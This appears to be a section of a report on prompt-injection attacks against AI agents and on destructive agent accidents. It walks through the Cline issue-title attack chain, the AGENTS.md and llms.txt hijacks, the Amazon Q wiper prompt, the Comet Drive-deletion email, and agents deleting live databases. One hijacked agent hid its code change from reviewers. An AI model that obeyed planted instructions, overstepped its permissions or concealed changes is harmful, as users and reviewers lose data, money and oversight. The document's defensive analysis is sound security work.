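Anyone with a GitHub account could file the Gemini CLI bug report, but the agent that would read it could run commands in an environment that held the project's token. Tokens of this kind often allow changes to a project's code. The harm a planted instruction can do depends on what the agent reading it can do. Sewani writes that a browser assistant that can only summarise is a low risk, while one that can send email, run commands or make payments is a valuable target.

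Brodt and colleagues place privilege escalation between the foothold and the harm. They use the term to mean overcoming the model's refusals, whereas it ordinarily means gaining new permissions. An attack can involve either without the other, and many attacks need neither.

In the $3 licence attack, Zscaler had already given the agent a payment tool, so the attacker did not have to obtain any permission. Buying a key to clear an error is also a plausible step in a programming task, so the model had no obvious reason to refuse. The same is true of the Google Drive case, where the request to delete files read like routine tidying.

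An agent is more likely to refuse an order to send $5,000 to a stranger. Overcoming that refusal would be privilege escalation in Brodt and colleagues' sense, even though the agent's permissions would not change. The stolen-token attack is closer to the ordinary sense of the term. If it had worked, the attacker would have used the agent to gain permissions they had never held, although the agent's own permissions would have stayed the same.

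The labels in the survey suggest that few of its attacks depended on a jailbreak in the usual sense. Of the 33 cases that Brodt and colleagues mark for privilege escalation, only two are labelled as role-playing jailbreaks and one as a "semantic bypass". The most common labels are "control bypass" (12 cases) and "instruction override" (ten). A bypassed control may be a limit in the surrounding software, and an overridden instruction may only mean that the model followed the attacker's text instead of the operator's. So the attackers did not necessarily have to overcome a model's reluctance in all 33 cases.

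Attackers also try to avoid refusal by making their instructions look legitimate, and a model that refuses suspicious requests offers little protection against these. Unit 42 classed 85.2% of the persuasion methods in its data as social engineering, such as presenting an instruction as a security update, a test or a compliance task.

### Where persuasion becomes injection

If an injected request can look routine, its appearance is not enough to distinguish it from the other text that influences an agent. Concealment does not distinguish it either, because the text was in plain view in 37.8% of the placements that Unit 42 recorded, and most of the hidden text that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub was legitimate.

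Grammar is a better guide to whether a passage is an injection, but it is incomplete. Khodayari and colleagues counted a passage as an injection if it functioned as an instruction to a model rather than describing or quoting one. This definition works for a census, but it also includes site owners' requests to add context to AI summaries, which Google considered benign. The notice at the start of Unit 42's own article would also meet this definition, because it tells AI agents not to follow the commands quoted in the article, even though it is there to protect the agents' users.

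Nakibly and Babo therefore count hidden text as an attack if its purpose is to turn someone else's agent against the person or project it works for, regardless of who wrote it. This definition handles the notice correctly, but it would be too broad for visible text, because every misleading advertisement tries to get a buyer to act against their own interests.

An agent that shops has to distinguish advertising from injected instructions, and a running-shoe page that Unit 42 found contained both. The visible text called the shoe the best choice for serious athletes and offered it at half price. This is ordinary advertising, which an agent comparing shoes should read with a sensible shopper's skepticism. The injection was in text positioned off the screen, which was made to look like an urgent system message and told the agent to buy. If the user asked only for a comparison, an agent that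 obeys the hidden text spends money without the user's permission.

If the user asked the agent to buy the best running shoe for under $50 and the agent believed the praise, it would make a poor choice within the authority the user gave it. Calling this an injection would stretch the term to cover every successful sales pitch, although attacks on product rankings deliberately try to cause such choices.

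False statements are harder to classify than praise. The fake documentation site also showed its demand for a licence fee to human visitors, and a hurried developer might have paid. Even without the hidden directions, the claim that the software needed a licence could have been enough to make an agent pay, much as the false claim of approval was enough in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's refund email. An agent that pays because it believes such a claim has fallen for a fraud in the same way a person would. It still helps to check what the user authorised, since an agent with permission to buy software made a bad purchase, while one with permission only to fix a bug exceeded its task.

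Better information can also protect an agent from false claims. Zscaler's second case was a fake copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text on the copy described it as the authoritative site and listed invented trust ratings. None of the 26 models accepted the copy as real when they had the real site for comparison. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the copy in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another.

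The second hard example is a file that the agent is supposed to obey. Many coding agents look in the project folder for standing instructions, such as how to run the tests or format the code. The user wants the agent to follow these, so following text from a file is not in itself a fault. Nakibly and Babo note that a project telling its own agent to skip an issue is configuration, but an outsider telling the same agent to skip a security check is an attack.

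When a user downloads a stranger's project, however, the file's author and the agent's user are different people whose interests may conflict, even if the file's wording is the same as before. By opening the project, the user has arguably agreed to let the file determine how the code is formatted, but it would be hard to argue that they have agreed to let it make the agent send their passwords elsewhere. Attacks on coding agents through project files depend on the agent failing to make that distinction.

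An agent can apply it only if the agent knows who wrote the text, which can be hard to establish. GitHub projects often provide templates for people who file issues, and hidden text in a template ends up in every post made from it. If Nakibly and Babo had not checked for this, they would have blamed the wrong person for 60% of the finds their classifier confirmed.

Some projects make the problem worse by using hidden comments to leave notes for their own agents. In ten projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 such comments that recorded an approval or a bypassed check. Anyone who can comment could post an identical one. A model that sees only the text can't tell a real approval from a forged one, but GitHub records which account posted each comment, and the harness could check the account before the model reads the comment.

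## Running code: the Cline case and attacks on coding agents

Unlike making a payment for an attacker, which is a single harmful act, running an attacker's program gives the attacker access to whatever part of the machine the agent can use. The program can search for passwords, copy files or wait for a better moment, and the model cannot control what it does. Brodt and colleagues call this the most severe class of outcome. A second, conventional kill chain can begin at this point.

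Before the attacker's code runs, a developer can train the model to resist prompt injection or withhold the tool that runs code. Once the code has run, improving the model won't help, but ordinary security measures will, such as monitoring the network and cancelling stolen passwords.

Coding agents are the obvious targets because they run commands as part of their normal work. Brodt and colleagues' survey classifies seven of its 21 cases from 2025 and January 2026 as attacks on coding agents, and none of its 15 earlier cases. It lists two attacks on Devin under general agents and a worm that spread between coding assistants under worms. Including these three, coding agents were the target in ten of the 21 cases.

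Only two of the seven ended with the attacker's code running. Four stole data, and one planted a backdoor in a software project. The count also depends on where researchers looked, because four of the seven date from August 2025, when a single project documented more than two dozen flaws in coding assistants (*Agentic ProbLLMs*, 2026).

### The chain

The survey stops just before the Cline incident of February 2026, in which an attacker reached real users. Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an automated job to their GitHub project to sort incoming issues. Whenever anyone filed an issue, the job started Anthropic's Claude to read and respond to it. Claude could also run commands on the temporary machine that hosted the job.

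Adnan Khan, a security researcher, noticed the danger later that month. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, describes a chain with four links:

1. The attacker files an issue with an instruction in its title. The job copies the title into Claude's prompt, and Claude installs software that the attacker wrote.
2. The software runs on the temporary machine, where it can read the project's code but can't change it. However, the sorting job shares a cache (a store of files that jobs reuse to save time) with the job that publishes a test version of Cline every night. The attacker's software plants altered files there.
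3. The nightly job loads the altered files. The attacker's code now runs a second time, next to the tokens that Cline uses to publish its software.
4. The attacker copies the tokens and publishes their own version of Cline.

Only the first link needs a language model. Khan tested it on a copy of the project, and Claude ran his code in every attempt. He doesn't mention having to overcome a refusal, and programmers routinely install a tool before continuing with a task. The other links use methods security researchers already knew, and Khan had published a tool that automates the second link.

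In the seven-stage model, the cache provided both persistence and lateral movement. Altered files could remain there for hours after Claude had finished with the issue, and they carried the attack from a job with few permissions to one with many. Neither step involved an injected prompt, so a defender monitoring only the model's input and output would have missed both.

### Disclosure and misuse

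Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He tried to reach the company three more times over the next five weeks, then published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the sorting job within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. The next day an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they had working credentials for Cline on two software registries. He passed this on, and Cline replied on 11 February that it had cancelled all the old tokens.

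Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that staff had deleted the wrong token for npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software, and left the exposed one active. They had checked npm's management page, which listed no active tokens, but it did not display the exposed one.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The program itself was identical to the previous release, but the new version added a step that installed OpenClaw, another open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. Cline published a corrected version at 11:23 a.m., about eight hours later. The security company StepSecurity had detected the suspicious release within 14 minutes, judging by the time in its report, which is collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*.

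StepSecurity estimated about 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. A package with about 90,000 downloads a week would normally get about that many in eight hours. Automated systems also download packages, and one person may do so several times, so the figure is not a count of victims. Microsoft's threat intelligence team saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

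### How much harm it did

Cline describes the impact as low. It says the attacker delivered no malicious code, accessed no user data and never touched its code editor extensions, which most users have. GitHub's advisory also rates the incident as low severity. But OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists the release as malicious code.

Cline is right that the added software was not malware, since OpenClaw is a legitimate program. But nobody who updated Cline had agreed to install it, and the same step could have installed anything. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) points out that OpenClaw can run commands, read files and browse the web. An attacker able to send it messages could control the computer remotely, and security software would probably treat OpenClaw as an ordinary application. There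 is no evidence that anyone used it this way.

Cline's statement about user data seems to rest on the contents of the package. Cline audited the source code and every release on four distribution channels, but does not mention checking users' machines. Snyk, which has a security partnership with Cline, is more cautious and advises anyone who installed the release to replace the credentials on that machine.

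Khan found that the tokens in the nightly job could also publish the editor extension, which many users' machines update automatically. Cline had replaced those tokens on 9 February. If staff had made the same mistake with them as with the npm token, the attacker could have reached millions of developers.

### What is known about the attacker

Someone published the release with a token that Cline had failed to revoke. Cline's post-mortem explains how an attacker could have used the issue-sorting agent to get the token, but it does not identify an issue that did so, so it is an inference that the token was obtained this way.

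The evidence for that route is circumstantial but fairly good. Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly release jobs failed in an unusual way that Khan recognised as a sign of his own tool. He thinks someone had altered the cache and calls the sorting agent the most obvious way in, though he is not certain of it. He writes only that the person who published the package "presumably" exploited the same flaw. According to the AI Incident Database, an unknown actor "reportedly" did so.

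Anyone who stole the token through the sorting job almost certainly did so before Cline removed the job on 9 February, and used the token later. The anonymous message of 10 February also fits this order. Snyk states as fact that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure, but the order of events makes that unlikely. If the failed jobs show when the token was stolen, the theft happened about a week before Khan published anything, so his disclosure did not cause it.

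The security newsletter post *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* goes further, claiming with "HIGH confidence" that an unidentified GitHub user found Khan's public test project while Khan was still trying to reach Cline. It describes this user as a bug hunter who released the package "probably as a POC" (proof of concept). According to the companion post *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise*, the attribution came from an AI-run forensic tool. Public records may show which account did what and when, but they offer little evidence of motive. The choice of harmless software is consistent with a bug hunter, but also with a thief checking whether a stolen token still worked.

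### Where ordinary precautions would have broken it

| Link | Ordinary precaution | What Cline changed |
|---|---|---|
| Any GitHub user could start the agent | Let only trusted contributors start it | Removed the AI sorting jobs |
| The agent could run commands | Give an agent that sorts issues read access only | Will restrict any future automation to reading |
| The release job used a shared cache | Build releases without a cache | Removed the cache from all jobs that handle publishing credentials |
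| The nightly token could publish to all users | Use a separate package and token for test versions | Replaced long-lived npm tokens with proof of identity from GitHub's release system |
| The exposed token still worked after 9 February | Check that a cancelled token fails | Now tests the token itself, not just the management page |

The second and simplest precaution is to withhold command access, which an agent that labels bug reports doesn't need. Without it, the injected title could have caused little worse than a silly reply or a wrong label. Cline now says that giving a model command access while it processes strangers' text amounts to giving every GitHub user the same access. This is close to the test David C proposed for confused deputies.

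Snyk also advises developers never to paste issue titles into prompts, a practice it compares to SQL injection. Following this advice would help less, because the agent has to read an issue to sort it, and the attacker's words would reach the context window another way.

Snyk argues that neither prompt injection defences nor conventional hardening handles such chains well alone. But a release job without a cache would have kept this attacker from the publishing tokens, even with full control of Claude. The attacker could still have taken the key that Cline used to pay for Claude, but that would have been a much smaller loss.

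Cline's new publishing method uses credentials that expire quickly. A stolen one would have been useless by 17 February, but an attacker whose code is already running inside the release job might still use it there. Cline had also required a maintainer to approve production releases, but that check was part of its own release process, so someone holding the token could publish to npm without approval.

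A quick reply to Khan's report could have prevented the theft. The report had been waiting for 30 days when the first suspicious failure appeared. Cline said in its post-mortem that it was setting up a formal process for such reports, with deadlines. When an attack moves from prompt injection to conventional methods, defenders can have more time to notice it. The injection may take seconds, but this chain left traces for more than two weeks before it affected anyone outside the company.

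### Bug reports against other agents

eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reports that researchers found the same weakness when they examined Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex running in their makers' own GitHub projects. In Anthropic's project, a GitHub issue containing injected instructions led to code execution and exposed credentials, and Anthropic released several patches. Google rated the flaw in its project 10 out of 10 on the standard severity scale and changed how Gemini CLI handles trust when no person is present.

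In a test outside GitHub in June 2026, the security company Tenet planted fake bug reports that asked coding agents to run a harmless test package. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that agents at more than 100 companies ran it. The package came from the ordinary public registry and would have run with the developer's permissions. Tenet had identified 2,388 exposed organisations, but the ratio of the two numbers is an attack success rate only if agents at all 2,388 read a planted report.

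Singh, Yang and Chen of Concordia University ran a controlled benchmark, summarised by Vaughan (2026) in *IssueTrojanBench*, using malicious issues they wrote for two real open-source projects. The attacks succeeded 79% of the time. The 696 issues were all variants of six originals, so they test a narrower range of attacks than 696 separately written issues would. The success rate is also far above the 19% in Nakibly and Babo's replay of real GitHub attacks. The two tests used different agents and tasks, but researchers who build a benchmark may also write better attacks than most real attackers do.

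Reviewing code for security flaws carries the same risk. In July 2026 the AI Now Institute showed that an attacker could get Claude Code and Codex to run code while the agents were examining other people's software. A company that uses an agent to check suspicious code is deliberately giving it text that an attacker may have written.

### Stale instructions in llms.txt

Agents are built to trust files that exist to give them instructions, whereas they can at least treat strangers' text in an issue tracker with suspicion. Google Cloud classes these instruction files as a separate part of the attack surface on a developer's machine, alongside files that execute code, connect to services or extend other programs.

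Some websites publish a file called llms.txt to help AI agents use them. For a software product, the file often includes installation steps. Researchers at Pandex collected these files from the sites of large technology companies, defence contractors and Fortune 500 companies. According to *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* (Tom's Hardware), they found 237 references to software packages or web addresses that were missing, mistyped or out of date. Anyone could register many of the missing names.

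Pandex registered some and put harmless code behind them that reported back whenever it ran. The first agent ran the code after four minutes. According to a copy of the Ars Technica report on nostr.ae, a response came from inside a Fortune 500 company within an hour. A few dozen more came from other large companies and startups. The code also recorded which program had started each installation, identifying Claude, Codex and Nous Research's agent Hermes. Pandex found one case in which someone had already used the method to spread real malware. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* covers the same research.

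The study recorded agents acting, which most searches of the open web do not do. It cannot establish a success rate because nobody knows how many agents read the files but installed nothing.

It also falls outside the usual definition of prompt injection. The site's owner wrote the instruction in good faith, and the attacker changed only what the instruction led to. A filter that looks for malicious text would find nothing wrong with the file. Checking who owns the package before installing it would be more likely to catch the attack.

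### AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder

Codex and Cursor look for a file of standing instructions called AGENTS.md in the folder where they start. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) notes that Claude Code has also read this file since September 2026 if it doesn't find its own equivalent.

On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described one of these files, found in a customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, but it led a coding agent to try to install a package already known to be malicious. Forever's monitoring software blocked the installation before any code ran. Nobody knows how the file got there, but the company showed that a web page can save a file to that folder without a click, so the attacker may have used that route.

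Forever then ran the attacker's own file against Codex on an isolated machine. Codex carried out the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts, according to *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code did so in about half, according to rulestack's *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads* (2026). The original file targeted Codex, so the two tests may not have been identical. In both cases the attack could lead to code execution or theft of the user's login token.

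The risk depends on people starting agents in the Downloads folder. Forever says about half its customers do this, and it counted more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions there. Its claim that everyone who uses both a coding agent and a browser is exposed goes too far, because an agent started in another folder would not normally read the file. Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, and KIberblick rightly treats its report as partly an advertisement.

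Its claim that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch is also doubtful. Forever argues that an agent that obeys AGENTS.md is working as designed. But it explains that downloaded programs became less dangerous once operating systems required the user's approval before running them. Agent makers could similarly require approval before an agent follows instruction files from the web. Google's change to Gemini CLI shows that a company can alter what its agent trusts by default.

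Attackers can also reverse the chain, using conventional code to hijack an agent. NVIDIA's red team, which looks for flaws by attacking systems, showed that a compromised software library could write its own AGENTS.md file when it detected Codex. Codex then added a five-minute delay to the user's program and left the change out of its summary for reviewers. OpenAI replied that this adds little to the risk, since an attacker with a compromised library can already run code. That is true of the developer's machine, but the agent also put the attacker's change into the project's source code and helped hide it from reviewers.

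Attackers have used this order outside the laboratory. In August 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, started coding agents already installed on developers' machines with the agents' permission checks turned off. According to Snyk, the attackers used Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q to search for and steal information.

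## Deleting files and cloud resources

An agent can destroy data without running an attacker's program. If a user lets it tidy a cloud drive, it already has the permission needed to empty that drive. The harm depends on what the owner can recover, how quickly, and at what cost. A destructive action is one that leaves people without their data or a service, either permanently or until someone restores it.

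### Degrees of reversibility

Moving a file to the trash does the least harm because the owner can restore it in seconds, provided they notice before someone empties the trash or the service clears it. Permanent deletion skips the trash or empties it, so recovery depends on a copy somewhere else. In July 2026 the investor Matt Shumer said a coding agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, the agent used a command that bypasses the Trash, and Shumer had given it full access to the computer.

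The damage is worst when the agent also destroys the backups or the accounts people would use to log in and make repairs. The owner then has to rely on whatever copies other people have.

The service that stores the data can also affect how reversible a deletion is. In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, had its live database deleted by its own coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a test environment when it hit a credentials problem. It found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the same request deleted the volume's backups and that the outage lasted 30 hours.

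Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used the API, where deletions took effect immediately. The token it used also gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway offered tokens with narrower access.

According to Botcrawl, PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, began rebuilding from a three-month-old backup, filling the gaps from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway, which keeps off-site copies in case of disasters, later recovered the database. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the data as apparently restored in full. The company still lost more than a day of business.

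### The Amazon Q release

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS). In July 2025, AWS released a version of the assistant's extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code that contained an intruder's instruction to erase local files and cloud resources. The targets included stored data, virtual servers and user accounts, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q*. If the instruction had worked, some of the damage could have been severe.

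According to AWS (2025), its CodeBuild service automatically built proposed changes to the extension's public code, including changes from strangers. This let the intruder run code in the build environment and extract the project's access token from memory. The token allowed its holder to change the project's code, a permission AWS later called inappropriate for the build job. The intruder added the instruction, and AWS's release process packaged it with the rest of the extension.

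The Cline attack seven months later exploited a similar weakness, but probably through a language model, whereas the Amazon intruder needed only conventional methods.

mbgsec (2025), a security blog, reconstructed the timeline from public records. The intruder made the changes on the evening of 13 July, and set them to take effect only in the version built for release, so that tests would not reveal them. Version 1.84.0 came out at 20:29 UTC on 17 July. AWS removed the code from the project late the next day and released version 1.85.0 at 03:58 UTC on 19 July. The bad version was therefore the current one for about 31 and a half hours.

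It is unclear how many people received the version containing the wiper prompt. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports 964,000 installations, but that figure covers every version since the extension's launch.

The planted code was supposed to start Amazon Q's command-line agent with approval requests turned off and give it the instruction. According to the official vulnerability description, reproduced in Vulners' *CVE-2025-8217 Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code*, the code ran when a user opened the extension, but a syntax error stopped it from calling the agent. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) also attributes the failure to a syntax error and says the code changed nothing in customers' environments.

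AWSInsider instead attributes the failure to a badly formatted prompt that the assistant could not interpret. The official description is more specific and implies that the instruction never entered a model's context window. If so, the intruder never gained a foothold, and the incident provides no evidence about whether the model would have followed the instruction.

### Whether the intruder meant it to fail

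The intruder told 404 Media, which broke the story on 23 July, that the wiper was "designed to be defective". They said they wanted to expose Amazon's poor security and see whether the company would admit to it. AWS describes the incident as an attempted attack that it quickly contained, and does not discuss motive in its bulletin. The intruder and AWS agree that the code could not work, but a syntax error could be deliberate or accidental.

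The timing slightly supports the intruder's explanation. The story appeared in the morning, and AWS published its first bulletin that evening, so the intruder did not take the explanation from Amazon. But nearly six days had passed since the release, enough time for the intruder to notice that nobody was complaining of lost files.

The intruder's description of how they got in is only partly confirmed. They said they submitted a proposed change in late June from an account with no special access and received administrator credentials "on a silver platter". AWS confirms that the intruder got in through a proposed change. mbgsec found no activity in the project in June by the account that later planted the code, but the intruder may have used a different account.

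The intruder's motive makes little difference to the risk. According to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the intruder said they could have done far more damage with the access they had. Someone with the same access and worse intentions could have planted code without the error.

Amazon's first bulletin said only that someone had "attempted" to modify code. Two days later, AWS acknowledged that it had distributed the malicious code to users. McLaughlin, writing in The Information, concluded that AWS had failed the test the intruder claimed to be setting. AWSInsider dates the first bulletin to 19 July, which would put it before the press coverage, but AWS's own page and SC Media both give 23 July. AWS has withdrawn version 1.84.0, but the inert code remains on any computer that still has that version installed.

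### The Google Drive demonstration

An attacker can also use an email to reach an agent that can delete files. *From Inbox to Wipeout* (Rousseau, December 2025) describes a test of Comet, a browser with a built-in agent made by the AI search company Perplexity. Rousseau works at Straiker, which sells security for AI agents. The user in the test had connected Comet to Gmail and Google Drive, so it could read messages and move, rename or delete files.

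The attacker's email looked like a note from a colleague about tidying a shared drive. It contained instructions to organise the files, delete loose ones and those of certain types, and check the result. The user then asked Comet to look through their email and complete all their recent organising tasks. Comet treated the attacker's message as one of those tasks and moved the user's files to the trash without asking for confirmation.

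Straiker calls this a zero-click attack because the user does not have to follow a link in the email. But the attack depends on the user making a broad request. The user asked the agent to carry out whatever tasks it found in the inbox, so anyone who had the user's email address could add one. Rousseau does not report what happens when the user asks only for a summary of new mail, which would be harder for an attacker to exploit.

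### Why the model had nothing to refuse

Deleting loose files is a normal part of tidying a drive, so the email's request did not look harmful. Whether it was harmful depended on who had sent the email and whether the user still wanted the files, and the email's wording showed neither. The email also did not obviously conflict with the user's request, because the user had asked for this kind of task. The attack therefore went straight from entry to the final action, without privilege escalation as Brodt and colleagues define it.

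Rousseau also thinks the polite tone and numbered steps made the agent more compliant. She bases this on Straiker's test runs, but does not say how many there were or compare the email with a blunter version. She cites a study in which politeness affected how accurately ChatGPT-4o answered multiple-choice questions, but acknowledges it did not cover agents. Tone may have helped, but the ordinary nature of the task seems enough to explain the result.

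The attack was an indirect prompt injection, because the agent fetched a stranger's email, followed the instructions in it and discarded files that the user wanted to keep. The Hacker News reported that the attack used neither a jailbreak nor a prompt injection, but it was right only about the jailbreak. The email contained no attempt to override earlier instructions, so a defender who looks only for such attempts would miss it.

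### What the demonstration leaves open

Rousseau compares the attack to the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, in which malware permanently destroyed data. Her screenshot shows the deleted files in Google Drive's trash, where the user could still restore them. She advises companies to stop agents from emptying the trash without the user's confirmation, but she does not report that Comet emptied it. The files would be permanently lost only if Comet also emptied the trash or the user noticed the deletion too late.

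She also warns that the damage could spread quickly through shared folders and team drives. This is plausible, since colleagues would lose access to the same files, but she does not demonstrate it. She gives no success rate either, so it is unclear how reliably the attack works. Her demonstration does show that an agent with permission to delete files could clear out a drive because of one email, without the user approving any of the deletions.

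### Deletion without an attacker

Nobody attacked the agent that deleted PocketOS's database. Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected similar cases in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, written for the data-security company Cyera. They sorted 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7, then reviewed the results by hand. They verified 344 cases of harm by AI systems in business settings, of which 188 involved no outside attacker. They also counted 65 cases in which an agent deleted data or code, most of which involved coding agents that worked without a confirmation step.

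These figures are rough. The categories in the study add up to 218 cases, which matches neither total, and Halamish and Tokarev do not say how many of the 65 deletions were accidents. Some cases fit the subject poorly, such as a publicly accessible database behind a customer service chatbot. Halamish and Tokarev also write that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, whereas Railway says it recovered everything. The study is good evidence that accidental damage happens repeatedly, but it cannot show how often agents cause such damage, because nobody knows how many ran without incident.

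TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes an accident in September 2026 in which Claude Code reportedly deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The only source is a developer's Reddit post that is no longer online.

InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), whose title means "I broke something", explains the mechanism. The developer had asked Claude Code to copy some files, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten tasks went well. The eleventh involved rebuilding a test environment in which 614 folders were pointers to the live files. When the agent cleaned up the old environment, it followed the pointers and deleted the files they led to. It deleted about 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 should have been deleted.

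The project used Git, which stores earlier versions of files. The deletion also destroyed the stored versions on that computer. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the contents. The developer had told the agent not to touch the originals, but this was only an instruction to the model, and the agent still had permission to delete both the live files and their history.

Other accidents also began with a mistake about what the agent was deleting. In August 2026 an agent mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and erased it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. For cloud resources, Halamish and Tokarev cite a report that an internal coding agent at AWS chose to delete and recreate part of a live system, causing an outage of about 13 hours.

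Better models should make these mistakes less often, but a new model is not always an improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what the user intended, though still rarely. Its test of accidental data destruction found little difference, but measured only whether the model overwrote a user's changes while completing a task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two months later, reports that Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions.

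Astra also resisted 99.79% of the indirect injections in OpenAI's automated tests, up from 96.23% for Sol. Training can therefore reduce both accidents and successful attacks. Neither result measures what an agent can destroy when it does go wrong.

### The same permission in both cases

Accidents show what happens at the last stage of the kill chain, when an agent with a particular permission makes a harmful request, without an attacker having to get through any earlier stage. Surveys of attacks lack this evidence. Railway's system checked that the token was valid and deleted the volume. It would have done the same if a planted instruction had prompted the request.

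A control at this point therefore works against both mistakes and attacks. If PocketOS's token had covered only the test environment, the agent could not have used it to delete the live database. Railway has since applied its 48-hour delay to requests from programs as well, which helps if someone notices in time. By contrast, a filter that removes hidden instructions from web pages would not have helped PocketOS.

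Companies that plan for attacks and accidents separately may undervalue controls that guard against both. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* argues that security frameworks mostly assume an attacker, and notes that all seven failure modes added to Microsoft's list for AI agents in 2026 do so. Cyera sells products for this problem, but its point affects whether a control is worth its cost. A limit on deletion may look too expensive as a defence against rare attacks alone, but worth having if it also prevents accidents.

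A control that protects against accidents may still fail against an attacker. An accident destroys whatever the agent has misidentified, so a backup elsewhere on the same system may survive by luck. An attacker can tell the agent to find and delete the backups too, or to empty the trash after moving files there. The Amazon Q instruction targeted user accounts as well as data. To protect against both accidents and attackers, the backup or undo period has to be outside the agent's permissions, as Railway's off-site copies apparently were.

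## Making purchases and moving money

A company can restore deleted files from a backup, but it can recover a payment only if the recipient returns the money or a bank or card company reverses the transaction. Banks and card companies have long experience with thieves who use other people's cards. A hijacked agent poses a different problem because it pays from its user's own account.

### Three kinds of unwanted payment

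A payment is unauthorised if the user gave no one permission to make it. The running-shoe page with the hidden instruction to buy would cause an unauthorised payment if the user had asked only for a comparison, even though the agent had access to the card.

A payment can also be authorised but not intended. For example, an agent with permission to buy software might pay for a fake $3 licence key. The user allowed software purchases but would not have wanted this one. The same is true when a user who wanted red shoes glances at a basket containing blue ones and approves it.

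Finally, an attacker can influence a purchase that the user intends to make. A seller might falsely state on its page that the cheaper of two suitable pairs of shoes has been discontinued, so that the agent buys the more expensive pair. The user gets shoes that fit and may never learn that the cheaper pair was still available.

Checks designed to catch stolen cards test whether the person paying is the cardholder, using the security code, device, location, past spending and sometimes a one-time code. An unintended payment passes these checks because the cardholder gave the agent permission. A steered purchase looks even more ordinary because it involves a real shop, a normal price and the kind of product the user wanted. An unauthorised payment by a hijacked agent may also pass if the agent has saved card details, but the user will at least see a charge they never approved and can dispute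 it.

### How the Agent Payments Protocol works

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to give merchants and payment companies proof of what a user authorised. Google released it in 2025 with the support of more than 60 firms, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The proof consists of digitally signed records called mandates. Anyone can check a mandate's signature, and changing the mandate after it is signed invalidates the signature.

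Version 0.1 had three mandates. The intent mandate records what the user wants and on what conditions. The cart mandate lists the exact goods, price, delivery address and payment method. The payment mandate tells the card network and the bank that issued the card that an agent was involved, and whether the user was present. With the user present, a purchase goes as follows:

1. The user tells the shopping agent what to buy and confirms its statement of the request, which becomes the intent mandate.
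2. The agent asks merchants for offers and puts together a cart.
3. The merchant signs the cart.
4. The user's wallet provider supplies a token that stands for the card, so the agent doesn't handle the card number.
5. The user views the cart and payment details on a trusted screen and signs them, typically with a key stored on their own device.
6. The agent passes the signed mandates on, and the merchant's payment processor collects the money. The bank can still ask the user for an extra check, such as a one-time code.

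The merchant's signature proves that it offered those goods at that price and agreed to supply them. The user's signature on the cart proves that someone using the user's device approved that exact purchase, so a hijacked agent can't raise the price or change the merchant after the user has signed. Neither signature proves that the product description was true or that the agent chose well.

An absent user cannot approve a final cart, so they sign the intent mandate instead. It might permit the agent to buy two concert tickets, as close to the stage as possible, for no more than $1,000. The signature proves that the user accepted those conditions and the agent's written account of the request, but not that they approved any particular seats. A merchant who is unsure which seats the user would want can require them to come back and choose.

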